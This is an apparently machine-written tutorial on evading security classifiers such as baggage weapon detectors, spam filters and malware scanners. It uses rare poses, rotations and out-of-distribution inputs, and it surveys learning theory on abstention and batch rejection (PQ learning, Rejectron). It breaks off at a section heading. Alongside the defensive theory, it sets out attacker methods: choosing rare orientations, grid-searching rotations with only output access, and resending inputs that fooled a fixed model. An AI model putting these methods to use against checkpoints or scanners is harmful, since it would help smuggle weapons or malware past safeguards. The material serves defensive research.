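# Evading Security Classifiers with Rare Orientations and Other Inputs Missing from Their Training Data

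## How a security classifier learns, and how an attacker chooses its inputs

A security classifier is a learned model that labels inputs as harmful or harmless in a setting where someone has a motive to make it fail. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners and software that detects weapons in baggage X-rays. Evasion means changing or choosing an input, once the model is in use, so that the model labels something harmful as harmless. Much evasion research is about small computed changes to an image. But it is often simpler to give the classifier something real that its training examples hardly covered, such as a pistol lying at an odd angle in the tray or a program running on an unfamiliar machine.

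Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, worked on warning infantry squads of approaching people. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes one of its tests in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot's person detector to supply its training data. On the seventh day, Phil Root of DARPA challenged them to reach the robot and touch it undetected. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two more crept up under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind a fir tree he had stripped. Root told Scharre that none of the eight Marines was detected.

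This is thin evidence. Root certainly knew the work, since he managed both Squad X programmes, according to DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018). But he was recalling the episode for an author, and the details vary between accounts. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), for example, gives a week of training and a distance of 300 yards. The press accounts don't identify the model or the sensor. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes ground radar and cameras in a later experiment, which may or may not be what the Marines faced. The press accounts include no error rates or repeat trials, and they describe only five of the eight Marines. They also don't report how often the detector caught a Marine who walked up to it without using a trick on day seven, so we can't tell how much the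 tricks helped.

The tricks also differ in kind, because a somersault is an unusual pose, while a box hides the body and might defeat even a detector trained on every pose. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider, in *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), that the trial was "an early prototype test" and that detection exceeded expectations in the next, harder experiment, but gave no figures. Scharre cautioned that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023.

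In a controlled experiment on the same point, *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026), a study of person detection for search-and-rescue robots, trained each of several detectors twice, once on the full dataset and once with everyone lying down removed. Removing them lowered overall average precision (a score that combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are right) only modestly for most detectors. Average precision on people lying down fell almost to zero for every architecture.

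### Training, and the two distributions

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides the life of such a model into a training stage and a deployment stage. In training, engineers supply examples with labels attached, and an algorithm adjusts the model $f$ to reduce its average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the model's output on example $x_i$ is from the label $y_i$. Because this is an average, a kind of input that makes up 1% of the examples supplies 1% of the terms. A kind with no examples supplies none, and the answer that the model gives there is whatever happens to follow from fitting the rest.

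The trained model typically produces a score, and the system flags everything above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier labels harmless, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises false positives, so it can usually be lowered only slightly. If one bag in 100,000 holds a weapon and the false-positive rate is 1%, guards would open about a thousand harmless bags for each bag with a weapon. NIST notes that security uses need both rates to be very low, and that this requirement makes models more susceptible to attack.

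Write $P$ for the training distribution, the mix of inputs from which the training examples came, and $Q$ for the attack distribution, the mix that the attacker chooses to send. The miss rate depends on which of them supplies the harmful items:

$$m_P = \Pr_{x\sim P}\big[f(x)=\text{harmless} \mid x \text{ harmful}\big], \qquad m_Q = \Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[f(x)=\text{harmless} \mid x \text{ harmful}\big].$$

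Testers normally hold back part of the data and measure errors on it. This estimates $m_P$ but gives little information about $m_Q$, unless attackers happen to pick inputs in the same proportions as the data collectors did.

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it meets in use. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of work on data that change over time, classifies these changes by factoring the joint distribution of inputs and labels as $P(X,y) = P(X)\,P(y\mid X)$. $P(X)$ can change while $P(y\mid X)$ stays the same. A somersaulting Marine is a strange input but still a human, so the correct label is unchanged, and some researchers therefore call this "virtual" drift. The name is a little misleading in security work because, although the true boundary between the classes has not moved, training never determined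 where the model's own boundary should lie in a region without examples.

The second factor changes when the same features come to mean something else, as when malware takes on behaviour that used to mark harmless programs. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, attributes this mainly to the continual evolution of malware, and notes that security researchers commonly call every sort of shift concept drift. The term is clearer if it is kept for shift that builds up over time. This would exclude the Marines' tactics, which they devised in one morning without any slow change in how people move.

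If attackers send more harmful items of the usual kinds, the proportion of harmful inputs rises but the miss rate does not, because the miss rate is the fraction of harmful items that the classifier misses. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes a standard adjustment for this kind of shift, which recalculates the model's predicted probabilities with Bayes' theorem. Such adjustments do not help when attackers change *which* harmful items they send.

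The common remedy is data augmentation, in which engineers add randomly rotated, shifted, or darkened copies of the examples during training. This widens $P$, but only to include images that those transformations can produce. Turning a photograph of a walking Marine upside down leaves his limbs extended, so he still doesn't look much like a man tucked into a roll.

A pose can be hard for a detector for reasons other than rarity. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that several pedestrian detectors missed people seen from the side more often than people facing towards or away from the camera. They also missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, although straight elbows were three times as frequent in the data. Pose also affects broadly trained detectors. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) rendered 968 people in matched scenes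 and changed their poses while keeping the bodies and surroundings fixed. OWLv2, a general-purpose detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names, found 14.7 percentage points fewer of them after the change. Part of the drop came from size, since a crouching person fills fewer pixels, but at matched height the gap was still 10.0 points (with more uncertainty on a restricted subset). An attacker should therefore look for poses that the model handles badly, and rare ones are a sensible place to start.

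### What the attacker knows, and what he may change

How well an attacker can search for inputs that fool the classifier depends on his access to the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its training data and architecture, and can compute which changes to an input would move the score. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results. Sometimes he sees a confidence score, which shows whether his changes are helping, and sometimes only the final label. This limited access protects the classifier less than it might seem to, since recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. A "gray-box" attacker has partial knowledge. The Marines were an unusual example because they presumably knew nothing of the model's parameters but knew the training data very well, having been the subjects recorded in it.

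It also matters whether the attacker chooses inputs in response to the defender's model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that any attack procedure that ignores the model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the attacker adapts to the model, $Q$ changes whenever the model changes, so the defender has no fixed distribution to train against.

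Most research on adversarial examples has given the attacker a much narrower job. He receives an image $x$ drawn at random from $P$, with label $y$, and may add a pixel perturbation $\delta$, a small computed change to the values of individual pixels:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert < \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y).$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, and the limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small, often too small for a person to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would be held to the strictest form of these rules, making only changes that nobody could detect, and did not find a compelling one. A spammer writes his message from scratch. A malware author can alter his code freely as long as it still runs. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern of stickers, but knocking the sign over takes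 no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

An attacker who chooses a rare but natural input needs it to do its job (the knife must still be a knife, and the Marine must still arrive), but it doesn't have to be close to any starting image. Even a trivial change can be large under the usual pixel measures. Shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible to a person but counts as a large perturbation for most images. A defence against small perturbations can therefore fail against other changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which other researchers had failed to break under its own rules. They altered only background pixels, by as much as they liked, so that the digit stayed legible. The defended model misclassified every altered image. A simpler attack, with no access to the model's weights or training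 data, drew a line across the image at a random orientation and needed a median of six queries to find an error.

### Average error and the error an attacker gets

Suppose a weapon detector meets 100,000 harmful items distributed as in its training data. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general.

| Pose | Harmful items | Miss rate | Items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99,000 | 0.4% | 396 |
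| Rare | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| All | 100,000 | about 1% | 996 |

The average miss rate is 1%, so an attacker who leaves the pose to chance gets through 1% of the time. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and relies on the classifier's ordinary errors. An attacker who always uses the rare pose gets past the same model 60% of the time.

An ordinary test can easily miss this. A test set of 1,000 harmful items would contain about ten in the rare pose. If the detector missed six of those, the 95% confidence interval for the rare-pose miss rate would run from roughly 26% to 88%, and calculating even that requires a record of each item's pose. Medical imaging has the same problem, called "hidden stratification", although patients don't choose their subgroup in order to be misdiagnosed, as an attacker can choose a pose to avoid detection. *Recommendations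 on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) warns that performance on some subsets can differ from the average by more than 20%, particularly in uncommon subgroups, and recommends that developers test each relevant subset separately.

The average can also rank two models in the wrong order. Take a second detector that misses 0.8% of items in common poses and 30% in the rare one. Its average miss rate is 1.1%, slightly worse than the first model's, but it halves the attacker's success rate. Gilmer and colleagues advise readers to assume that any rise in ordinary test error makes a system less secure. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, disagrees in the same paper. He argues that security also depends on how easy errors are to find and repeat, and that the right trade-off depends on how often an attacker is present. The example supports his view, because the second detector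 misses fewer items overall once attackers using the rare pose bring more than about one in 300 of the harmful items. The break-even point can be higher. In a plot in the paper, one defence against pixel perturbations breaks even when an attacker is present 7.1% of the time.

If an attacker faces a 60% miss rate and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries gets through is $1 - 0.4^k$, which is 84% for two tries and 94% for three. Tries are often not independent, because most deployed models return the same output for the same input every time. A 60% miss rate may therefore mean that six weapons in ten always pass in that pose and the other four never do. In that case, an attacker who brings the same weapon back still has a 60% chance after three tries. Small changes in lighting and placement put most physical attacks somewhere between these extremes.

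The same dependence between tries helps the attacker after his first success. If each try independently had a 60% chance of passing, the probability of ten passes in a row would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. With a fixed model and an input he can reproduce exactly, it is 60%, because an input that passes once will pass every time. *A Research Agenda* (2019) calls any fixed model a "sitting duck" for this reason, even one with randomness built in. It argues for models that keep changing their decision function while in use, but doesn't offer a complete design.

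The consequences of a failed attempt vary just as much. A man caught with a knife at a checkpoint does not get to try again, and a social media site may ban an account that uploads forbidden images. But a malware author with his own copy of the scanner can test hundreds of versions privately and send out only one that passed.

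## Theory: what can be guaranteed when the attacker chooses the inputs

An ordinary test estimates a classifier's error under $P$, while its owner needs to know the error under $Q$. The first figure limits the second only if $Q$ stays close enough to $P$. Suppose that a true rule $f$ gives every input its correct label, that $h$ is the trained classifier, and that $\Lambda$ is the largest value of the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ on any input. Then

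$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)=\sum_{x:\,h(x)\neq f(x)} \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x)\;\le\;\Lambda\sum_{x:\,h(x)\neq f(x)}P(x)=\Lambda\,\mathrm{err}_P(h).$$

Let $P$ be the ordinary distribution of inputs and $Q$ the attacker's. If the attacker sends no input more than $\Lambda$ times as often as it occurs under $P$, the classifier's error rate under $Q$ is at most $\Lambda$ times its error rate under $P$. The same bound holds for the miss rate if $P$ and $Q$ include only harmful items.

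In the invented example above, the rare pose made up 1% of harmful items and the attacker used nothing else, so the ratio is 100. The average miss rate was 0.996%, which gives a bound of 99.6% on the miss rate for this attacker. That bound is almost uninformative, and the true figure was 60%. To guarantee that the detector misses no more than 5% of what this attacker sends, the defender would need an average miss rate of 0.05%. The ratio of 100 also assumes that the attacker draws at random from all harmful items in the rare pose. If the attacker finds one image that works and sends only that, the ratio is one divided by the image's probability under $P$, and it may be extremely large. If the attacker sends only inputs that have zero probability under $P$, the ratio is infinite, and a detector with no error under $P$ can still miss all of them.

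Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, note that work on distribution shift commonly assumes a limit on $Q/P$, and that under this assumption a learner never needs to decline an input. The assumption is reasonable for patients at a second hospital, for example, but an attacker has an incentive to violate it.

### Two rules that fit the same data

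Suppose a scanner measures one number $x$ for each bag, and the harmful bags are exactly those whose number lies in some unknown interval $[a,b]$. All the training bags fall between 0 and 10. Those below 4 are harmless and those from 4 to 10 are harmful, so the data fix the left end of the interval but show only that the right end is at 10 or beyond. The attacker then sends a bag with $x=12$. The intervals $[4,11]$ and $[4,13]$ both agree with every training label, but the new bag is harmful only under the second.

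The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner must treat the bag the same way in both, and any label it gives is wrong in one of them. If $Q$ consists only of such bags, the learner's error rate on $Q$ is 100% in that case. Labeling by coin toss gives an expected error rate of 50% in both cases. More training data from $P$ would not help, since $P$ never produces a 12. Calling every unfamiliar bag harmful would prevent the miss but cause a false alarm whenever the shorter interval is the true one.

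The classifier can avoid this problem by abstaining, which means giving no label and passing the input to another check, such as a hand search. A learner that abstains on everything above 10 makes no error under either interval. More generally, *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on systems that learn by imitating an expert, concludes that a guarantee that holds under arbitrary shift has to assume some structure or give up on answering on every input.

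Kalai and Kanade point out that a learner that abstains wherever the training data leave the label open can end up abstaining on every test input, even when $Q=P$. Suppose that all the training bags were harmless. A harmful interval could still sit in any gap between two neighbouring training values, and practically every new bag falls into some gap, so the learner needs a way to tell which gaps matter.

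### Repeating one mistake

A fixed model repeats its mistakes, so an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong and then keep sending that input. In *A Research Agenda*, Ian Goodfellow calculates how much this raises the error rate. If the ordinary error rate is $r$, the attacker needs $1/r$ tries on average to find a mistake. Against an image classifier with 2% error, that is about 50 tries, and the error rate over 10,000 submissions rises to 99.51%. Limiting that rate to 5% over the same 10,000 submissions would require an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000, and a longer deployment would require a lower one.

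Abstaining by a fixed rule lowers $r$, because the model declines many of the inputs it would have got wrong, but the attacker can repeat any error that remains. The same is true of an out-of-distribution detector that evaluates each input separately. Fixed randomness helps a little more, but an attacker who finds an input on which the model usually errs still succeeds more than half the time.

Goodfellow's counterexample is a classifier that memorises its inputs and abstains on any it has seen before. An attacker then gains nothing by resending an input that fooled it, and the attacker's success rate falls back to $r$ or below. Goodfellow offers this as an illustration and acknowledges its faults. Two people may honestly submit the same email, and an attacker can add a little noise to each copy. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also collect thousands of different inputs that fool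 it in advance and send each one once. The memorising classifier's one advantage over every fixed model is that its decision on an input depends on what else has arrived.

### Using the attacker's own batch

A year later, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned that advantage into a theorem. Their learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and also $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to label, and rejects everything outside $S$. Two quantities measure its performance:

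$$\mathrm{rej}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S],\qquad \mathrm{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\in S \text{ and } h(x)\neq f(x)].$$

The learner succeeds at "PQ learning" if, with high probability, the sum of the two is at most a chosen $\epsilon$. This must hold for every $P$ and $Q$ and for every true rule $f$ in a known class $C$, such as all intervals.

The definition limits rejections under $P$ rather than $Q$ because an attacker may send a batch in which every item deserves rejection, so no learner can promise few rejections under $Q$. The rejection rate under $Q$ is still at most $\mathrm{rej}_P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The density ratio is more useful here. Inputs that are both rejected and at most $\Lambda$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$ make up no more than $\Lambda\cdot\mathrm{rej}_P$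 of the attacker's inputs, so a learner can't avoid answering on inputs that are well represented under $P$.

The batch of test bags lets the learner handle the case in which all training bags were harmless. The learner rejects any gap in the training values that contains more than $k$ test values, and labels everything else harmless. The true harmful interval contains no training values, so it lies inside a single gap. The learner makes no errors if it rejects that gap and at most $k$ if it doesn't. With equal numbers of training and test bags, an average gap holds about one honest test value, so honest traffic will rarely produce a gap with 50.

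Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of rules:

1. Train $h$ on the labelled examples in the ordinary way.
2. Search the class for a rule $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the still accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If the disagreements make up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ differ, and go back to step 2.
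4. Otherwise stop, and let $h$ label whatever is left.

In the scanner example, $h$ might be the interval $[4,10]$. The interval $[4,13]$ agrees with $h$ on all the training bags but not on the bags at 12, so if the attacker has sent enough bags at 12, the algorithm rejects everything between 10 and 13.

An ordinary training program can do the search in step 2. The algorithm builds a dataset with $n+1$ copies of each training example, labelled as $h$ labels it, and one copy of each accepted test input, given the opposite label. The rule with the fewest errors on this dataset disagrees with $h$ on as many of those test inputs as possible without disagreeing on any training example, since a single training disagreement would add at least $n+1$ errors and the test batch has only $n$ inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test batch, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$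 rounds.

The true rule $f$ belongs to the class and agrees with $h$ on the training data, so it is among the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, no candidate disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch within the accepted region. The errors of $h$ are its disagreements with $f$, so they are also limited to that share. The algorithm very probably rejects few honest inputs too. It never rejects a training example, and a rejected region that is built from a limited number of simple rules and contains none of the $n$ training examples will very probably contain almost none of $P$.

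How simple the rules must be depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. It is 2 for intervals, because no interval can take in the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron achieves $\mathrm{err}_Q\le 2\epsilon^*$ and $\mathrm{rej}_P\le\epsilon^*$, where

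$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals, with a million labelled examples, a million test inputs and $\delta=1\%$, the guarantee is at most 3.1% errors and 1.5% rejections. For a linear rule over 1,000 features ($d=1{,}001$), reducing $\epsilon^*$ to 1% takes about 1.8 billion labelled examples. These are worst-case bounds and a real system may do better, but the slow rate is unavoidable for some classes. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for these classes no PQ learner can get the sum of errors and rejections below a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$ on average, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from $Q$. By comparison, ordinary learning has an error of roughly $d/n$ when $P=Q$.

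A second version of the theorem covers a white-box attacker. The learner first trains $h$. The attacker sees the training data, $h$ and the code, then replaces any number of the honest test inputs with inputs of his choice. The learner then chooses $S$. Because Rejectron is deterministic, the attacker can work out in advance which inputs it will reject. Even so, he can cause errors on only a small share of the batch, and the algorithm rejects only a small share of the inputs he left alone. The rate is again about $\sqrt{d/n}$, and a matching lower bound depends on the size of the training set or the batch, whichever is smaller.

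Their experiment is much more modest than the theorems. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lower-case letters and then imitated a spammer. For each letter, they found one image that the classifier got wrong, made 3,000 near-copies by slightly changing a single pixel, and mixed these with an equal number of honest images. SelectiveNet, then a leading method for abstention, misclassified the attacker's copies. Its abstentions don't depend on the rest of the batch. When capital letters replaced the copies, its error rate was only 0.81%, so the repetition caused the failure. A simplified variant of Rejectron trained a second model to distinguish the training images from the batch and rejected images that appeared to come from the batch. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few honest images on both tests. However, thousands of near-copies of eight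 images are easy to detect, and a more inventive attacker would vary them more.

### Putting a price on abstention

PQ learning sets separate limits on errors and on rejections of inputs from the training distribution, and having to meet both causes the slow rate. Kalai and Kanade instead assign a loss of 1 to a wrong label and a smaller fixed loss $\alpha$ to an abstention, and the learner tries to keep the total loss low.

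Their method considers every rule in the class that fits the training data and asks how much the batch would cost if that rule were the true one. It then chooses a probability of abstaining on each test input so that the worst of these costs is as small as possible. The learner already holds everything this calculation needs, namely the training data, the batch and the class. It therefore does as well in the worst case as if it had known $P$ and $Q$. Against a white-box attacker who has replaced some of the batch, the average cost per input is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

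$$\alpha\cdot(\text{share of inputs replaced})+\frac{2d\log_2 2n+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The second term is back to the ordinary rate of roughly $d/n$. If a hand search counts a twentieth as much as a wrong label and the attacker has replaced a tenth of the batch, the first term is 0.005. For intervals with a million examples, and $\delta=1\%$ again, the second term is only 0.00009. The defender's total loss is about what it would be if someone had pointed out the attacker's inputs and he had searched only those.

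When the inputs come from a fixed $Q$, the same method gives a gentler density-ratio bound on the expected cost. If no input is more than 100 times as common under $Q$ as under $P$, the abstention term disappears and the learning term becomes about 100 times larger. More data can therefore solve the problem of a rare pose that has *some* training examples, although it may take a great deal. For a pose with no examples, the method must rely on abstention.

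### Computing time and moderate shift

These guarantees assume a program that finds the best-fitting rule in a class, which is NP-hard for many simple classes. Engineers train neural networks anyway and usually get good results, but the guarantees don't apply to those networks. Much of the work since 2021 has aimed to find algorithms with guarantees on running time as well.

One approach, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), makes a coarser decision. The learner either accepts the whole batch and labels it accurately or rejects all of it, and it must accept if $P=Q$. The early algorithms compared averages of products of features between the training data and the batch. They could reject the whole batch over a tiny difference, so an operator whose traffic changes a little every day could not use them.

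*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems for training distributions with a convenient shape, such as a Gaussian. Its algorithm looks for a polynomial in the features whose average square is much larger on the batch than on the training distribution. If it finds one, almost all the inputs with extreme values of that polynomial must come from outside the training distribution, so it removes them and searches again. This gave the first PQ learners for linear separators whose running time is not exponential in the number of features. It also gave batch tests that accept a shift about as large as the target error.

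*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends the filtering approach by also using the label that the trained classifier gives each input. One class that benefits is rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D and E) or …", which is how an analyst might write a malware signature. For a rule with $s$ such clauses over $d$ features, the running time falls from roughly $d^{\sqrt{s}}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$. But the result requires every feature in the training examples to be an independent fair coin flip, which is far from true of real programs.

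Some assumption of this kind seems to be necessary. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that when nothing is known about $P$, rejecting single inputs is computationally no harder than rejecting whole batches. A learner that rejects a batch can tell it from the training data. They turn this ability into a weak test for single inputs, then strengthen the test by dividing the inputs into regions until each region is mostly foreign, mostly familiar, or accepted by the learner. Researchers already had strong evidence that rejecting single inputs is intractable even for linear separators, so that evidence now applies to batches too. For linear separators, the problem becomes tractable if the learner can get labels for inputs it chooses before the batch arrives. A security team can sometimes provide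 these labels, for instance by packing a test bag and scanning it.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient accept-or-reject algorithms for neural networks with one hidden layer, again under conditions on the training distribution, but working detectors have many layers. The definitions are also still changing. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for batch rejection when no rule in the class is perfect, and shows that meeting it is at least as hard as ordinary learning with imperfect rules.

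### Where the assumptions give way

Rejectron's guarantee needs a rule in the class that is right about every input, in training and in use. If the best available rule errs on a share $\eta$ of both distributions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee that its error rate and its rate of rejecting honest inputs are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 3.5% for $\eta=1\%$. The best bound so far, from Chandrasekaran and colleagues, also allows far more errors than the best rule makes. If that rule errs on 0.1% of each distribution and the learner may reject 5% of honest inputs, the bound allows errors on about 4% of the batch. Making the class rich enough to contain a perfect rule raises its VC dimension $d$. Neural networks with millions of parameters generally have VC dimensions in the millions or higher, so the bound guarantees nothing at realistic sample sizes.

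The true rule $f$ must also stay the same. This assumption is reasonable for a knife seen from a new angle but not for evolving malware, where $f$ can change.

The need for a batch is harder to avoid. A checkpoint has to decide on each bag as it arrives, and a virus scanner that waits for a batch lets programs run before it has checked them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a platform could review the day's images overnight and take down the bad ones late, which makes sense for content moderation. Their theorem also covers future inputs from the same $Q$, but it doesn't cover an attacker who changes tactics after the learner has fixed $S$, because the new inputs no longer come from that $Q$.

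Another limitation is that the guarantee gives almost no protection against a rare attack, such as a lone smuggler's, because it limits errors as a share of the *whole batch*. If one bag in 100,000 holds a weapon, a classifier could miss every weapon and still have an error rate of only 0.001%. Bringing $\epsilon^*$ down to that level would take about five trillion labelled examples, even for intervals. The guarantee does protect against a spammer, who has to send many messages and so leaves a cluster in the batch.

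The number of rejections must also be manageable. In the interval example, rejecting 1.5% of a million honest bags means 15,000 hand searches. A spam filter can treat abstentions as spam, as Goodfellow notes, though some mail will be lost. Because the limit on rejections applies to $P$ as a whole, it gives less protection to honest people whose inputs were rare in training. Goldwasser and colleagues warn about this and advise against using PQ learning where a group is missing from the training data, as dark-skinned faces were for some commercial gender classifiers. They recommend collecting better data or not using machine learning at all. An attacker might also send strange but harmless inputs to keep the human reviewers busy, and none of the bounds limits how many of those the system will reject.

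### What random testing can miss

Without a usable guarantee, a defender might test the classifier on random variations of known inputs and hope to find the weak spots first. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, show why this can fail. Suppose an input lies at distance $s$ from a flat decision boundary in a space of $N$ dimensions, and the tester tries random changes of size up to $R$, where $R\ge s$. The chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

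$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{s^2}{R^2}\right)^{N/2}.$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. Each random change to it has less than a one in ten million chance of crossing the model's decision boundary, even if the change is up to ten times as large as the smallest one that would cross it. An attacker who can compute the gradient of the model's loss can instead move the image straight towards the boundary.

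Vulnerabilities in real networks were easier to find with random changes than the formula predicts, though still hard. The researchers trained networks to separate pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of such images, and a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. When the changes were up to twice the size of the successful attack, at least one fooled the network on 0.17% of those images. This rose to 2.6% at five times the size and 41% at ten times. The 41% would have been close to zero if the boundaries were flat, so they evidently bend a good deal. For ResNet50, a larger network trained on full-size photographs, the figure at ten times the size was only 2.5%.

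The formula depends on the number of dimensions, so it matters less for poses than for pixels. Three angles describe the orientation of a rigid object. In three dimensions, with the same flat boundary, a single random change of up to ten times the distance to the boundary crosses it about 43% of the time. A defender can therefore search the orientations of one object quite thoroughly, by random sampling or with a regular grid. The attacker can do the same, and can also choose the object and its surroundings.

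## Experiments with rotated and shifted images

Three numbers describe how a flat image has been rotated and shifted: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. An attacker can therefore try nearly every combination, which is impossible with pixel perturbations. Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard found in 2015 that small rotations fool neural networks. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017, revised 2019) measured how much searching through rotations and shifts can reduce the accuracy of ordinary image classifiers. It also compared several search methods and tested defences. Other researchers have since reused its set-up.

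### Three ways to search

Put the centre of the image at $(0,0)$. Turning the image by an angle $\theta$ and then shifting it by $(\delta u,\delta v)$ moves the pixel at $(u,v)$ to a new position $(u',v')$, where

$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v.$$

For example, with $\theta=30°$ and a horizontal shift of 3 pixels, a pixel at $(10,0)$ moves to about $(11.7,\,5)$. Most pixels land between grid positions, so the software blends neighbouring values. It fills the empty corners with black.

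Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of roughly a tenth of the image, which a person would hardly find confusing. Given an image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker looks for the setting that gives the model the highest loss:

$$\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta}\; L\big(T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\,y\big),$$

where $T$ is the transformation above. This is the same problem as for pixel perturbations, except that the attacker chooses three numbers and not thousands.

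The researchers tried three attacks. The gradient attack starts from a random shift and angle and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, which requires full knowledge of the model. The worst-of-$k$ attack samples $k$ combinations of shift and angle at random and keeps the one on which the model does worst. Grid search tries all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles (one every two degrees). Worst-of-$k$ and grid search only require access to the model's outputs.

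### What the search finds

The experiments used a small network on MNIST, a residual network on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the percentage of test images that each standard model classified correctly.

| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One at random | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
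| Gradient attack | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

A tester who rotated and shifted the ImageNet images at random would measure an error rate of 37%, but an attacker who searched the grid of rotations and shifts would raise the same model's error rate to 69%. On CIFAR-10, trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift per image cut accuracy from 93% to 20%.

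The failures are concentrated in certain images. If every transformation had the same independent chance of fooling the CIFAR-10 model, only $0.61^{10}$ of the images, or less than 1%, would survive ten tries, but 20% did. For ImageNet, the same calculation predicts 1%, but 48% survived. Most images had only a few transformations that fooled the model, while a sizeable minority had many. If a fifth of all transformations fool the model on an image, ten random samples will include at least one of them 89% of the time. If only one in 775 does, the chance is about 1%, and the attacker needs to search the full grid.

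Rotating images reduced accuracy more than shifting them, and doing both reduced it further. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 66% under a grid search of shifts alone and 25% under one of rotations alone. For the ImageNet model, the figures were 60% and 45%. Part of the ImageNet model's resistance came from the common practice of training on randomly cropped copies of each photograph. Without the crops, its accuracy under grid search was 17%.

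The models fail on rotated and shifted images even when no part of the image leaves the frame, so cropping does not explain the failures. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by surrounding each image with a black margin wide enough that nothing was lost and retraining the models on the padded images. Accuracy under grid search was 7% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet.

These figures don't convert directly into miss rates for a security classifier. The images show digits, animals, vehicles and household objects, and any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, even one that confuses two breeds of dog. A smuggler gains nothing if a scanner mistakes his pistol for a revolver. The researchers also rotated and shifted the images in software and could see the model's answer to all 775 versions, whereas a traveller can't position a bag on a belt to within two degrees and may get only one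 try. But he can turn the object more than 30 degrees, and he can also tip it towards or away from the camera, which shows the classifier a different side of it.

### Why following the gradient fails

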